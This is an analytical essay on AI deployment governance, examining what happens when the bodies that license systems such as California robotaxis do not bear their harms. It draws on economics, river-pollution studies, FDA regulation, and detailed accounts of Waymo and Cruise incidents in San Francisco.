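# When the body that approves an AI deployment does not bear its harms

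## Who approves an AI deployment and who bears its harms

Many AI systems need permission before they may operate in public. State agencies license driverless taxis, national regulators clear diagnostic software for hospitals, and phone makers decide which apps to admit to their stores. When one of these systems fails, the harm often falls on people other than those who approved it. The question of whether institutions make bad decisions about risks that other people bear is older than AI.

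At 5:14 p.m. on 20 December 2025, during a power outage in San Francisco, dispatchers sent an ambulance towards the corner of Natoma and 7th Streets. A disabled robotaxi run by Waymo blocked it on the way. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline at 5:28, and called again at 5:55 to ask when someone would come to move the car. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, according to comments that the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) filed with the state.

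Two state agencies, not the city, had licensed the robotaxi. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits driverless cars on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) permits them to carry paying passengers. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025) states that local governments have "little control or oversight" of the cars on their own streets. The patient waited and the city paid its crew and dispatchers for the lost time, while the state agencies paid nothing.

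### Terms

An *approving body* is the agency, court, company or legislature that must consent to a deployment, or whose rules replace that consent. Congress, for example, does not review applications to release chatbots, but if it forbids states to require such applications, it has in effect given the consent itself. A *harm bearer* is the person, city, hospital, state or country harmed by a failure.

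Economists use the word *externality* for a harm or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. The late ambulance was an externality of Waymo's business, and the County Transportation Authority describes the same problem when it writes that operators "may not fully internalize the risks" of poor performance. Licensing is one of the standard remedies, because the state can take into account harms that the company ignores. This works only if the state has some reason to consider those harms. If it has none, its decision to grant the permit creates the same kind of externality, and there is usually no higher authority to correct it.

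That second-level failure, the *mismatch*, occurs when one body approves a deployment, someone else bears the harm, and the harm affects the approving body weakly or late.

When more than one level of government could regulate an AI deployment, the law determines which of them is the approving body. Under *preemption*, a higher level of government's law displaces a lower level's. In the United States, federal preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides it into two kinds. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. It is implied when courts infer it, either because federal regulation covers a field so fully that it leaves no room for state law, as in nuclear safety, or because state law conflicts with federal law, so that a company cannot obey both or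 the state rule obstructs Congress's goals. An express clause does not rule out implied preemption, so a state can lose authority over a risk that the clause doesn't mention. Supporters of broad preemption cite uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents argue that states can experiment, that state governments are closer to voters, and that state courts fill the gaps regulators leave.

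A preemptive law can be a *floor*, which sets a minimum that lower governments may exceed, or a *ceiling*, which forbids them to go further. ChangeLab Solutions gives the federal Clean Water Act as an example of a floor. States may set stricter water quality standards, and they have done so. A ceiling can also be partial. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the Great American AI Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would displace state rules aimed at AI model development for three years but leave state laws on the use of AI in place.

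Buzbee (2007) argues in *Asymmetrical Regulation* that floors and ceilings are not mirror images. Under a floor, other regulators and the courts can still act, so they can make up for a federal standard that is too weak or out of date. A ceiling leaves the whole decision to one institution at one time. The case for a ceiling is that it gives manufacturers certainty, but if that institution is slow or badly informed, nobody else is allowed to step in. A city that bears the harm can therefore protect itself under a floor, but under a ceiling it depends entirely on whether the body above it takes notice of that harm.

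### Four routes from harm to decision

The harm from an AI deployment can reach the body that approved it as information, money, political pressure or a legal challenge. These categories are this reference's own. A *feedback channel* is any arrangement that opens or strengthens one of these routes.

Information is the simplest of them: the approving body learns that a failure happened, where, and how bad it was. San Francisco's fire department has 31 internal documents on incidents with driverless cars, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). A deputy chief collects them and raises them with the companies, which does not by itself inform the state. Waymo reports its stoppages in detail to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) but claims confidential treatment for the reports. As a result, the city,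 whose responders know how a blocked street affects an ambulance, cannot see how long the cars stood or how near they were to a fire station.

Financial costs affect an approving body directly when it must pay damages or loses revenue. They can also affect it indirectly, when the company it licensed has to pay and becomes more willing to accept tighter terms. In July 2026, Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, proposed an indirect charge of this kind, which would recover the city's costs whenever a driverless car impedes an emergency response.

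Voters and the officials they elect can apply political pressure. In September 2026, San Diego's city council called for more safeguards around robotaxis (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). How much influence such a call has depends on who elects whom. The governor, whom the whole state elects, appoints the CPUC's commissioners, and about one Californian in fifty lives in San Francisco. Local politicians therefore look for other ways to exert influence. On the night of the outage, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, contacted Waymo himself. The following July he stood beside a congressman, Kevin Mullin, who was proposing federal standards to keep robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

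A legal challenge forces the approving body to defend its approval in court, and perhaps to redo or withdraw it. In *Berkovitz by Berkovitz*, which reached the U.S. Supreme Court, the family of a child who contracted polio from an oral vaccine sued the federal government for licensing the vaccine and releasing the batch.

A successful suit for damages is a legal challenge that also makes the approving body pay for the harm. Such suits seldom succeed against regulators, because American law protects them. California Government Code Section 818.4 frees state and local bodies from liability for harm that results when they grant a permit or fail to revoke one, as long as the law leaves that decision to them. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for wrongs by its employees, has a similar "discretionary function exception." Cass (1987) quotes Congress's explanation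 that the exception should bar claims against regulatory agencies for abuse of their discretion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* gives two respectable reasons for this protection, which are that judges should not second-guess policy through injury claims and that officials who fear lawsuits may avoid sound decisions. A regulator that had to pay for every harm it allowed, and gained nothing from the benefits, would have good reason to refuse nearly everything.

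The protection covers only discretionary decisions. Federal courts ask whether the official had a choice and whether it was the kind that involves public policy. If a binding rule told the official exactly what to do, there was no choice and the exception does not apply. The Supreme Court let the Berkovitz family's suit go ahead on that ground. The California Supreme Court reasoned similarly about a county that had issued a building permit without the proof of workers' compensation insurance that state law required. Somewhat perversely, an agency exposes itself to suits if it sets exact standards and then ignores them, but stays protected if it keeps its standards vague. As of August 2025, according to the County Transportation Authority, neither the DMV nor the CPUC had adopted minimum safety performance standards for driverless cars. Nothing suggests that they held back for fear of lawsuits,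 but a plaintiff would have had no such standard to cite.

### A test for a mismatch

For a given decision and a given harm, a mismatch exists when both of these conditions hold:

1. The approving body and the harm bearer differ.
2. At least one of the four routes is closed or slow, and the approving body would have decided differently if that route had been open and quick.

A route is slow when the harm reaches the approving body only after the decision it should have informed. For example, an agency might receive reports of blocked ambulances only after it has allowed a larger fleet.

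Distance alone does not meet the test, because every national regulator is far from most of the harms it deals with, and many of those harms still affect it. A regulator can also be close to a harm without bearing it. The CPUC has its headquarters in San Francisco, near City Hall, but it has a different budget and electorate from the city that runs the ambulances.

Condition 2 has a second half because immunity closes or narrows the direct money route for most American regulators. If the test required only a closed route, we would find a mismatch almost everywhere, and the test would be uninformative.

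The test applies to one harm at a time, because the same agency can be well connected to one harm and poorly connected to another. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for vehicles, orders companies to report collisions involving automated cars, including some as minor as a scraped bumper. The County Transportation Authority notes that the order does not cover unplanned stops or cars that obstruct emergency crews.

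Information about the ambulances did eventually reach regulators. Popular Science's *Self-driving taxis blocked an ambulance and the patient died* reports that, according to San Francisco's fire department, two Cruise cars held up an ambulance in August 2023, four days after the state approved round-the-clock service. Cruise denied it. Nearly three years later, in July 2026, the federal agency NHTSA issued a call to action, announced in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. Its letter to the developers described a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. Part of the delay may be no one's fault, because it takes many cases to identify a pattern and fleets were smaller in 2023. Still, the episode is some evidence that information was slow to reach the agency, since it reacted publicly once it had identified the pattern.

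It is weaker evidence on whether a permit decision would have been different (condition 2). Nobody can observe the decision that an agency would have made with better information. The nearest substitutes are comparisons between similar decisions by bodies with open and closed routes, or between one body's decisions before and after a route opened. Better information may not have changed the decision. San Francisco's transport agencies have pressed the DMV and the CPUC for performance standards and gradual deployment, and by September 2025 the state had adopted neither. Perhaps the regulators gave too little weight to the harm to the city. Or perhaps they understood it well and judged that the benefit to riders was larger, in which case the city lost the argument but there is no mismatch.

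### Capture, moral hazard and harms nobody could foresee

A bad approval can also have causes other than a mismatch, and these need different remedies. One is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Suppose a commissioner who hopes for a job at a taxi company approves its fleet, although the cars block her own street every morning. She is fully informed and bears some of the harm herself, so more incident reports would not change her decision, but a rule against taking such jobs might. The two problems can overlap, because an agency can favour an industry with few consequences for itself when the people harmed have no vote over it.

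Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the harm. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* reported that the White House has proposed a framework that would shield AI developers from lawsuits. If a developer tested its models less because of that shield, that would be moral hazard, because the protection would have changed the developer's conduct. A mismatch between who approves a deployment and who bears its harms requires no such change. An agency may be as careful as it ever was and still approve badly because the relevant harm never reaches it. Immunity for permits can cause both problems at once if officials grow careless because they know their agency will not pay damages.

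Some harms are impossible for an approving body to foresee, however close it is to them. A vaccine reaction that strikes one recipient in a million has about a 97 percent chance of not appearing at all in a trial of 30,000 people. If a regulator approves the vaccine on the strength of that trial, the resulting harm is bad luck. But if reports of the first cases don't reach the regulator before it approves the next batch, further harm may be due to a mismatch. The harms from stalled robotaxis were foreseeable. The fire department had complained of a blocked ambulance in 2023, and, as the Municipal Transportation Agency told the CPUC, everyone knows that power cuts and earthquakes will happen.

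### Six arrangements

The table lists six arrangements in which the body that approves an AI deployment does not bear its harms. One of them, *model-level approval*, is a single decision about an AI model itself, made before anyone knows the model's many uses. Its opposite is *use-level approval*, a decision about a system in one setting, such as a hospital ward or a city's streets. The entries on routes show roughly where harm gets through most easily and where it is most obstructed. A closed route in the last column counts as a mismatch only if it also meets condition 2.

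| Arrangement | Approving body | Harm bearer | More open routes | Closed or slow routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis in California | DMV and CPUC | Cities, emergency crews, other road users | Information about collisions | Information about stoppages; money; pressure from a single city |
| Medical devices | US Food and Drug Administration | Patients and hospitals | Information, through incident reports | Money; legal claims over some approved devices |
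| Content moderation across borders | A platform company | Users and communities in other countries | Information, through user complaints | Political pressure and legal challenge from abroad |
| Federal preemption of AI rules | Congress | States and their residents | Political pressure, through elections | Legal claims that rest on displaced state law |
| Model-level approval | A national licensing authority | People in every setting where the model is in use | Information from tests before release | Information from later uses |
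| App stores | The company that runs the store | Users of an app and third parties | Information, through reviews; money, through lost customers | Political pressure; legal challenge |

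## Does distance from harm lead to worse approvals?

The argument that it does has three steps.

1. An approving body responds to the benefits and harms that reach it.
2. Some harms of a deployment reach it weakly or not at all, while the benefits reach it in full.
3. It therefore approves some deployments that do more harm than good.

The argument fails without the clause about benefits in step 2. An agency that heard equally little about benefits and harms would have no reason to lean towards approval. An agency could plausibly hear more about benefits, because a company that applies for a permit has every reason to tell the agency about them, whereas a patient whose ambulance came late may not know that there was a permit to contest.

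### Fiscal equivalence and the decentralization theorem

Economists first worked on this problem when they asked which level of government should provide which public services. Mancur Olson proposed a rule in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (1969). As Feld summarizes it in *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures*, the people who benefit from a public service, those who pay for it and those who decide on it should be the same group. If some of the cost falls on outsiders, those who decide will want too much of the service, and if some of the benefit goes to outsiders, they will want too little. A robotaxi permit breaks the rule in the first way when riders across a state get the service and one city's streets are blocked.

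Taken literally, fiscal equivalence would require a separate government for every service, since different groups of people depend on a fire station and a river. Real governments provide many services, so some mismatch is normal.

Wallace Oates's 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism* dealt with the choice between central and local provision. *The New Dynamics of Fiscal Federalism* (2025) restates his *decentralization theorem*. Under the theorem, letting each local government choose its own level of provision is better than having the centre set a uniform one if people want different things from government, those with similar wishes live near each other, there are no spillovers (externalities that cross a border), and there are no savings from operating on a large scale. When there are spillovers, *Optimal fiscal federalism* describes a trade-off between central provision that is too uniform and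 local provision that neglects the neighbours. According to *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007), however, larger spillovers can reduce the centre's advantage if local governments spend more than the centre would, because the neighbours then benefit from part of the extra spending.

Oates's theory supports the three-step argument only in part. In his account, a central government errs by treating different places the same, for instance by licensing robotaxis on the same terms in a dense city and a desert town, but it still takes every resident into account. A state agency that cared equally about all Californians would count the full harm of a blocked ambulance in San Francisco. We can conclude that the state approves too much only if we also assume that it gives some residents' harms less weight than others'. It may do so if any of the four routes is closed or slow.

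### A numerical model

Suppose that a state agency is deciding whether to permit a fleet of robotaxis. The numbers are invented and could stand for millions of dollars a year. The fleet would bring benefits of 10, all of which the agency counts. It would also do harm of 12. Of that harm, 3 reaches the agency in full, perhaps because companies must report collisions. The other 9 falls on a city, and the agency gives it a weight of 0.25, which means that four units of harm to the city count as one. The agency's sum is

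10 − 3 − (0.25 × 9) = +4.75

and it approves the fleet. The true sum is 10 − 12 = −2, so it should have refused.

If *w* is the weight on the city's harm, the agency refuses when 10 − 3 − 9*w* is negative, which means *w* must exceed 7/9, or about 0.78. An agency that ignores a fifth of the city's harm (*w* = 0.8) still makes the right decision, so there is no mismatch by the test in the previous section. But a reform that doubled the weight from 0.25 to 0.5 would not change the decision, because the agency would still see a surplus of 2.5. At the original weight, the agency would refuse only if the city's harm exceeded 28, which would make the total harm more than three times the benefit.

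In many approvals, the agency also decides how much to allow. Suppose that the first hundred cars bring benefits of 10, the second hundred 9, the third 8 and so on, as the fleet spreads to streets with fewer riders, and that every hundred does harm of 5.5 to the city. The best fleet is 500 cars, because the sixth hundred would bring benefits of only 5. An agency that counts a quarter of the harm, about 1.4 per hundred, allows 900. A partial reform does help here, because an agency that counted half the harm, 2.75 per hundred, would stop at 800.

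The bias can also lead a body to refuse a project whose benefits exceed its harms. Suppose a city is deciding whether to approve a project with total benefits of 10 and total harms of 4. Its own residents would receive 2 of the benefits and bear 3 of the harms. If the city ignores outsiders, it calculates a net benefit of 2 − 3 = −1 and refuses, although the true net benefit is 10 − 4 = 6. To approve the project, it would need to give outsiders' benefits and harms only slightly more than one seventh of the weight it gives its residents'.

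One rule covers both cases. Let *B* be the total benefit and *H* the total harm, and let *b* and *h* be the fractions of each that the approving body counts. It approves when *bB* is greater than *hH*, or equivalently when

*B* / *H* > *h* / *b*

A body that counted all the benefits and harms would approve a project whenever *B*/*H* exceeded 1. The state agency in the first example counts all the benefit but only 5.25 of the 12 units of harm, so it approves any similar project whose benefits exceed 44 percent of its harms. The city counts a fifth of the benefit and three quarters of the harm, so it approves one only if the benefits exceed 3.75 times the harms.

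If *b* and *h* are equal, the errors cancel, and even a very distant body makes the right choice between approval and refusal. The bias comes from the difference between *b* and *h*. Nobody can observe these fractions directly, but we can look at how decisions change when the harm falls on different people and little else changes.

### Evidence from rivers

River pollution is a good test case because the direction of flow determines who bears the harm. A government that permits a factory or settlement near the point where a river leaves its territory keeps the jobs, while much of the pollution flows to its neighbour.

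Sigman (2005), in *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies*, compared water pollution permitting by US states with permitting by the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under the Clean Water Act, the EPA's regional office issues a state's permits unless the EPA has authorized the state to issue and enforce its own. States took over at different times. Sigman combined measurements of five pollutants at 501 river stations between 1973 and 1995 into an index of water quality. The main test was whether water quality at a station changed when the state upstream took over its own permits. Since Sigman compared each station with itself over time, fixed differences between places, such as a nearby city, could not explain the result.

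Water quality was 4 percent lower downstream of states that ran their own permits. Where a river itself formed the border, it was 6 percent lower if at least one of the two states ran its own permits, but that result weakened when Sigman changed how the analysis treated distance from borders. The 4 percent main result also shrank to 2 percent and lost statistical significance when Sigman used annual averages instead of summer ones. Sigman also found no significant sign of dirtier water just before the border, which we might expect if states were lax about pollution that would soon leave them.

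Sigman put the environmental cost to downstream households at $17 million in 1983, less than 0.2 percent of the $11 billion a year that another study estimated as the Act's total benefits. Sigman did not conclude that the federal government should take the permits back. Federal standards had left states enough discretion to neglect their neighbours anyway, and state control may bring better information and more flexibility that outweigh a loss this small. The Act may also require more pollution control than is worth its cost, in which case some laxity would be a gain.

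Sigman could not study what happens to a place when a border moves closer, because the state borders in that study never moved. In Brazil, districts often split off to form new counties, and the number of counties rose from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000. Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, matched the changing maps to 5,989 measurements from 372 pairs of monitoring stations. The stations in each pair stayed in place while new borders appeared between or around them. Lipscomb and Mobarak measured pollution by biochemical oxygen demand, which rises with the amount of organic waste in the water, mostly sewage.

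Pollution rose by about 3 percent for each border the river crossed between two stations. It also rose by 1.5 to 3 percent for each kilometre closer a station was to the border where the river left the county. Lipscomb and Mobarak calculated that a typical new border, which adds one crossing and moves the exit from 6 kilometres away to 3, raises pollution by about 9 percent.

They also looked for the decisions behind these numbers. Brazilian counties control zoning, and satellite images showed that night-time lights along rivers grew slightly faster in stretches that had become the downstream end of a county. This fits local water experts' explanation that counties tolerate settlements without proper sewers where the waste will soon flow into another county. Pollution from soil erosion, which a county can hardly steer towards one stretch of river, showed no such pattern.

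New borders are not random, since a growing district may be more likely both to break away and to pollute. Lipscomb and Mobarak therefore also compared places that had split but whose borders had moved by different distances, and checked that the pattern was absent in the years before a split. These checks make the study stronger evidence than Sigman's that the border's position itself matters.

A third study, *Water Pollution Progress at Borders* (Kahn, Li and Zhao, 2015), examined a reform in China after which harm to a neighbouring province could damage a leader's career. The central government decides which provincial leaders to promote, and it had long rewarded economic growth. From 2006, it also judged them on chemical oxygen demand, another measure of organic pollution, including at monitoring stations on provincial borders. Leaders downstream could complain if the water arrived dirty.

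*Why does water pollution get worse at political boundaries?* (American Economic Association, 2015) covers 499 water-monitoring stations from 2004 to 2010. Before the reform, pollution at border stations averaged 12.6 milligrams per litre, about 70 percent more than at interior stations. Afterwards, it fell by about 2 milligrams per litre more at border stations than at interior ones. The effect was stronger where governors were young and had more of their careers ahead of them.

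Part of that extra fall may be because border rivers were dirtier, so an equal percentage cut would remove more pollution there. A 20 percent cut everywhere would lower the average reading by about 2.5 milligrams at border stations and 1.5 at interior ones. But other evidence suggests that leaders did pay special attention to borders. The paper industry discharges the most of this pollution, and after the reform new paper mills opened further from border stations, with no similar change in their distance from interior stations. Pollutants that the government had not targeted also did not improve more at the borders. The 2013 working paper version, *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders*, notes that several of these, including lead and mercury, are more dangerous to health than the one the government chose. A related University of Chicago study, *Using Political Incentives to Fight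 Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*, found that Chinese officials enforced water rules more heavily on firms that the central government tracked, while other firms continued to pollute.

A study of air pollution had a similar result. Hatfield and Kosec found in *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers* that American metropolitan areas divided among more local governments have dirtier air. To isolate the effect of the number of governments, they used only the variation in that number that natural topography could explain.

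The river studies are good evidence for step 1 of the argument, that approving bodies respond to who bears the harm. They are much weaker evidence about AI, because people downstream live outside the territory of the government that allows the pollution and cannot vote there, while San Franciscans can vote in California's elections. The studies therefore don't show how far a state neglects a city inside its own borders. If anything, Sigman's comparison is evidence against such neglect, because downstream residents did better when the higher level of government issued the permits.

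The sizes of the effects do not carry over to AI either. Sewage has known effects, it flows in one direction, and gauges can measure it on both sides of a border. An AI system can cause kinds of harm that nobody thought to measure when the approving body decided, and its benefits and harms may affect people on the same street.

### Visible and invisible errors

Drug regulation seems to contradict the argument. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not take the drugs it approves or pay for the injuries they cause, yet many critics have long accused it of approving too few drugs. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) gives the usual explanation. When the FDA approves a bad drug, newspapers can name some of the victims and blame the agency. When it delays or rejects a good one, people also die, but they lie in an "invisible graveyard" because nobody can say which of them the drug would have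 saved.

This explanation accepts step 1 and reverses step 2. The agency responds to the effects that reach it, and the harms of approval reach it more fully than the benefits. Suppose a drug would bring benefits of 10 and harm of 4, and the agency counts all the harm but only 30% of the benefit. It sees 3 − 4 = −1 and refuses, although the true net benefit is +6. The totals are the same as for the city that ignored outsiders, but here everyone affected is within the FDA's territory, and the people neglected are patients who will never know what they missed.

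*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) provides the classic evidence that drug regulation costs more than it saves. In 1962, Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and it removed the 180-day deadline for the FDA to object to a drug. The average number of wholly new drugs then fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. Peltzman used the size of the drug market to predict that about 41 a year would have appeared under the old law, so the new law seemed to account for the entire fall. Peltzman weighed the money that consumers no longer wasted on useless drugs against the value of the useful ones they never got, and estimated a net loss equal to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

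The evidence is less clear on whether the law held back bad drugs more than good ones. Peltzman used evaluations by the American Medical Association to sort drugs, and placed 8 of 80 from 1960–62 in a group with no established effect, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964–70. The drop suggests that screening worked, but Peltzman discounted it because the money wasted on poor drugs, as a share of what new drugs were worth to consumers, was roughly the same before and after the law. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) commented on the estimate in the same journal.

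Even if Peltzman's estimate is right, it does not show that fear of blame made the FDA too cautious. The article leaves out the law's effects on drug safety, which could offset some of the loss. The fall in new drugs also followed from a stricter law, which the FDA would have had to apply even if it had no fear of bad press. The law's origin is better evidence for the blame explanation. The FDA had kept thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, off the American market under the old rules, but reports of deformed babies in Europe still alarmed the public and helped the new law through Congress. Peltzman also found that hospitals took up new drugs more slowly than other buyers before 1962. He suggested that a large institution may fear the publicity of one wrong decision, though slow committees could explain the delay equally well.

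A direct test would compare the FDA's caution with the right amount of caution. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, attempted this for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States, and Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) published a later version in a journal. A clinical trial can mislead in two ways. Let *α* be the chance that an ineffective drug passes and *β* the chance that an effective one fails. For a trial of a given size, lowering one raises the other. Leaving aside harm to the patients in the trial itself, the expected cost of a testing rule is

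P(ineffective) × *α* × *C*₁ + P(effective) × *β* × *C*₂

where *C*₁ is the cost of approving an ineffective drug with side effects and *C*₂ the cost of rejecting an effective one. The researchers based these costs on the severity of each disease and calculated the trial size and the *α* that made the total cost lowest.

The usual standard is an *α* of 2.5 percent for every disease. In the 2015 version, the best value for pancreatic cancer was 27.9 percent, because patients who will soon die without treatment lose little by trying a drug that fails. The best value was 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.2 percent for prostate cancer, so the usual standard is too lax for that last disease.

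These results fit Oates's complaint about central government better than they fit the invisible graveyard. The standard is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others because it is uniform. If regulators had set it out of fear of visible deaths, we would expect it to be too strict in nearly every case. Montazerhodjat and Lo add that medicine took its conventional error rates from other industries, particularly manufacturing. Fear of blame may still slow the FDA in other ways, such as by leading it to demand more data, but a study of this threshold would not detect that.

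### Which way the bias runs

An approving body will tend to approve too much when it counts benefits more fully than harms. This is likely when the harm comes in many small incidents, is hard to trace to the system that caused it, or falls on people with little influence over the decision, while the benefits go to an applicant who can argue for them or to the body's own voters. The body will tend to approve too little when a failure would be dramatic and easy to blame on the approval, and when those who would have benefited live elsewhere or don't know they would have benefited. Device clearance is harder to classify, because approval can also limit the legal claims of injured patients.

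Both biases can affect the same decision. A robotaxi that kills a pedestrian produces a police report and a news story with the victim's name. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance by four minutes may leave only a line in a dispatcher's log, and even if the patient dies, nobody can be sure the delay mattered. A regulator could therefore be too strict about collisions and too lax about blocked streets. More reporting on blocked streets would then correct an error, but more publicity for collisions could make the regulator refuse cars that are safer than the drivers they would replace.

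## Approval by a higher level of government: robotaxis in California

Since 2023, California's regulators have had to respond to robotaxis that hit or endangered people and to robotaxis that only blocked the way. Some of these incidents harmed a city's services, and others threatened state workers. Comparing the regulators' responses therefore gives a rough check on whether an approving body reacts differently depending on who bears the harm.

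### Who decides what

Federal, state and local governments could each have a say over a robotaxi. An ordinary car with added sensors can meet NHTSA's federal safety standards, but a car without a steering wheel needs an exemption. In July 2026, NHTSA let Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, charge for rides in up to 2,500 such cars over two years. Funk (2026) reported in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* that Zoox still had to secure state and local approval.

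In California, a company first applies to the DMV for a deployment permit and describes its *operational design domain*, meaning the places, road types, speeds and weather in which its cars are designed to drive. The DMV grants the permit if the application is complete and the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of causing an accident, a death or an injury, or of making an injury worse. The company needs new approval before expanding to another area.

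A company that wants to carry passengers then goes to the CPUC, which also licenses limousines and other hired cars. Companies can charge for rides in the CPUC's deployment programmes but not in its pilot programmes. To charge for rides without a safety driver, a company needs the DMV permit, insurance and a Passenger Safety Plan. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), in which its staff approved Waymo's latest expansion, lists what the plan must cover, including how riders will find the right car, how they can reach a human during the trip, and how the company will respond to assaults in shared rides. Because the DMV already judges how the cars drive, the CPUC concentrates on passengers rather than on other people the cars may affect, such as someone waiting for an ambulance.

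The commissioners vote on a company's first application to charge for driverless rides. Later changes that affect the safety plan, including a larger territory, go to the commission's staff, who check only whether the change fits the commission's existing rules. Anyone may protest, but not by arguing that the rules are bad policy. The commission adopted the main rules in November 2020, before any company in the state was charging for driverless rides.

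Cities do not issue permits for robotaxis. When San Francisco (2023) asked the CPUC to rehear its decision on Waymo, it also complained that it lacked the tools to enforce traffic law against driverless cars. A company does, however, need an airport's written consent to serve passengers there. San Francisco owns its airport, so it can keep robotaxis away from the terminals, although it has no such power around its fire stations.

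### The vote of August 2023

In December 2022, Waymo asked the CPUC for permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour and with no limit on the number of cars. The city protested. It wanted the commission to collect more data and to approve the service in steps, with each step depending on how well the cars had performed.

By 7 August 2023, the city had told the commission of more than 50 cases in which driverless cars had interfered with first responders. Jeanine Nicholson, the fire chief, testified that day that her staff had filed 55 written reports. Cars had blocked the exits of fire stations, forced fire engines to reverse out of streets, and driven into emergency scenes. In the year to June 2023, the city had also logged almost 600 incidents of all kinds, including blocked buses and trams, and the number had risen sharply since March.

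Waymo told the same meeting that it had sent staff to retrieve a car 58 times and that retrievals had taken ten minutes on average. Nicholson pointed out that a fire can double in size in one minute.

The city's figures have weaknesses, some of which San Francisco acknowledged. Companies did not have to track or report these incidents, so the count depended on complaints from residents and city workers. It also combined Waymo's cars with those of its rival Cruise, which General Motors owned. The city gave no figure for how often human drivers block fire engines. A commissioner had already proposed new reporting rules in May 2023, citing incidents of this kind. The commission adopted them in November 2024, 15 months after it voted on the permits.

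On 10 August 2023, the commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout the city, day and night. It set no limit on fleet size and attached no conditions about emergency crews. Its president, Alice Busching Reynolds, said the commission had to decide on the evidence and on "the proper scope of our authority," according to The Verge. She said she expected the companies to work with first responders and city officials to address their concerns.

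San Francisco applied for a rehearing a month later, arguing that the commission had used too informal a procedure to build an adequate record, had failed in its legal duty to protect passengers and the public, and should have reviewed the environmental effects. The commission amended its resolution that November but did not withdraw the approval. Baker (2026) notes in *Track 1A Decision*, a proposed set of new rules, that the Waymo approval has since "withstood legal challenge."

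### Cruise

The DMV acted much faster than the CPUC. On 17 August 2023, a week after the vote, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a San Francisco fire engine on its way to an emergency. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown it video that ended before the dragging, and the DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this at the time.

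Under the CPUC's rules, a company loses its permission to charge passengers as soon as the DMV suspends its permit. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country within days, and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The episode shows that California can stop a robotaxi company within weeks. It also shows a weakness in how the state gets information about harms. The DMV's first account of the collision came from the company whose permit was at stake, and the DMV would have known less if no other agency had seen the full video.

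### The outage of 20 December 2025

The power cut that delayed the ambulance at Natoma and 7th Streets put far more pressure on the city than any single incident in 2023. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency found 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports involved more than one car. Most came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the time Waymo says it suspended service.

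Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Dispatchers were also handling about 40 percent more emergency calls than on an average day.

Besides the late ambulance, the fire department recorded two other cases. At the substation fire that had caused the outage, firefighters had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic to make room for other crews. Later, another Waymo blocked a unit on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. The dispatcher trying to have the car removed was still on hold 21 minutes after the city had first warned the companies to keep away from the area. Waymos also blocked public transport in seven incidents, and one transit vehicle ran 41 minutes late.

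The city cautioned that it keeps these records to run emergency services, not to measure the effect of robotaxis. It could not cleanly separate the effects of stalled cars from those of the outage, and most of the additional emergency calls had nothing to do with driverless cars. It also believed that the reports undercounted the problem, because staff had more urgent work than filling in forms. The comparison with one ordinary Saturday is good evidence that trouble rose sharply, but it does not measure how much the city's overall emergency response slowed.

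Waymo knew much more than the city. It disclosed that 829 of its cars were in the outage area that day and that they had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. In 96 percent of these, the car eventually drove on without anyone fetching it. The city's 42 reports equal less than 3 percent of Waymo's total, but the two numbers count different things, because one report could concern several cars and many stoppages were probably too short for anyone to complain.

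The 96 percent figure offers limited reassurance because it does not measure how long the cars stood. A car that blocked a street for half an hour and then drove off would count in the 96 percent. Someone had to collect the other 4 percent, which could be as many as 64 cars. Waymo's confidential reports to the CPUC would show how long the cars stood. In February 2026, San Francisco asked the commission to promptly reject confidentiality claims for stoppages on public roads. The city warned that companies such as Uber and Lyft had been litigating similar arguments for more than a decade.

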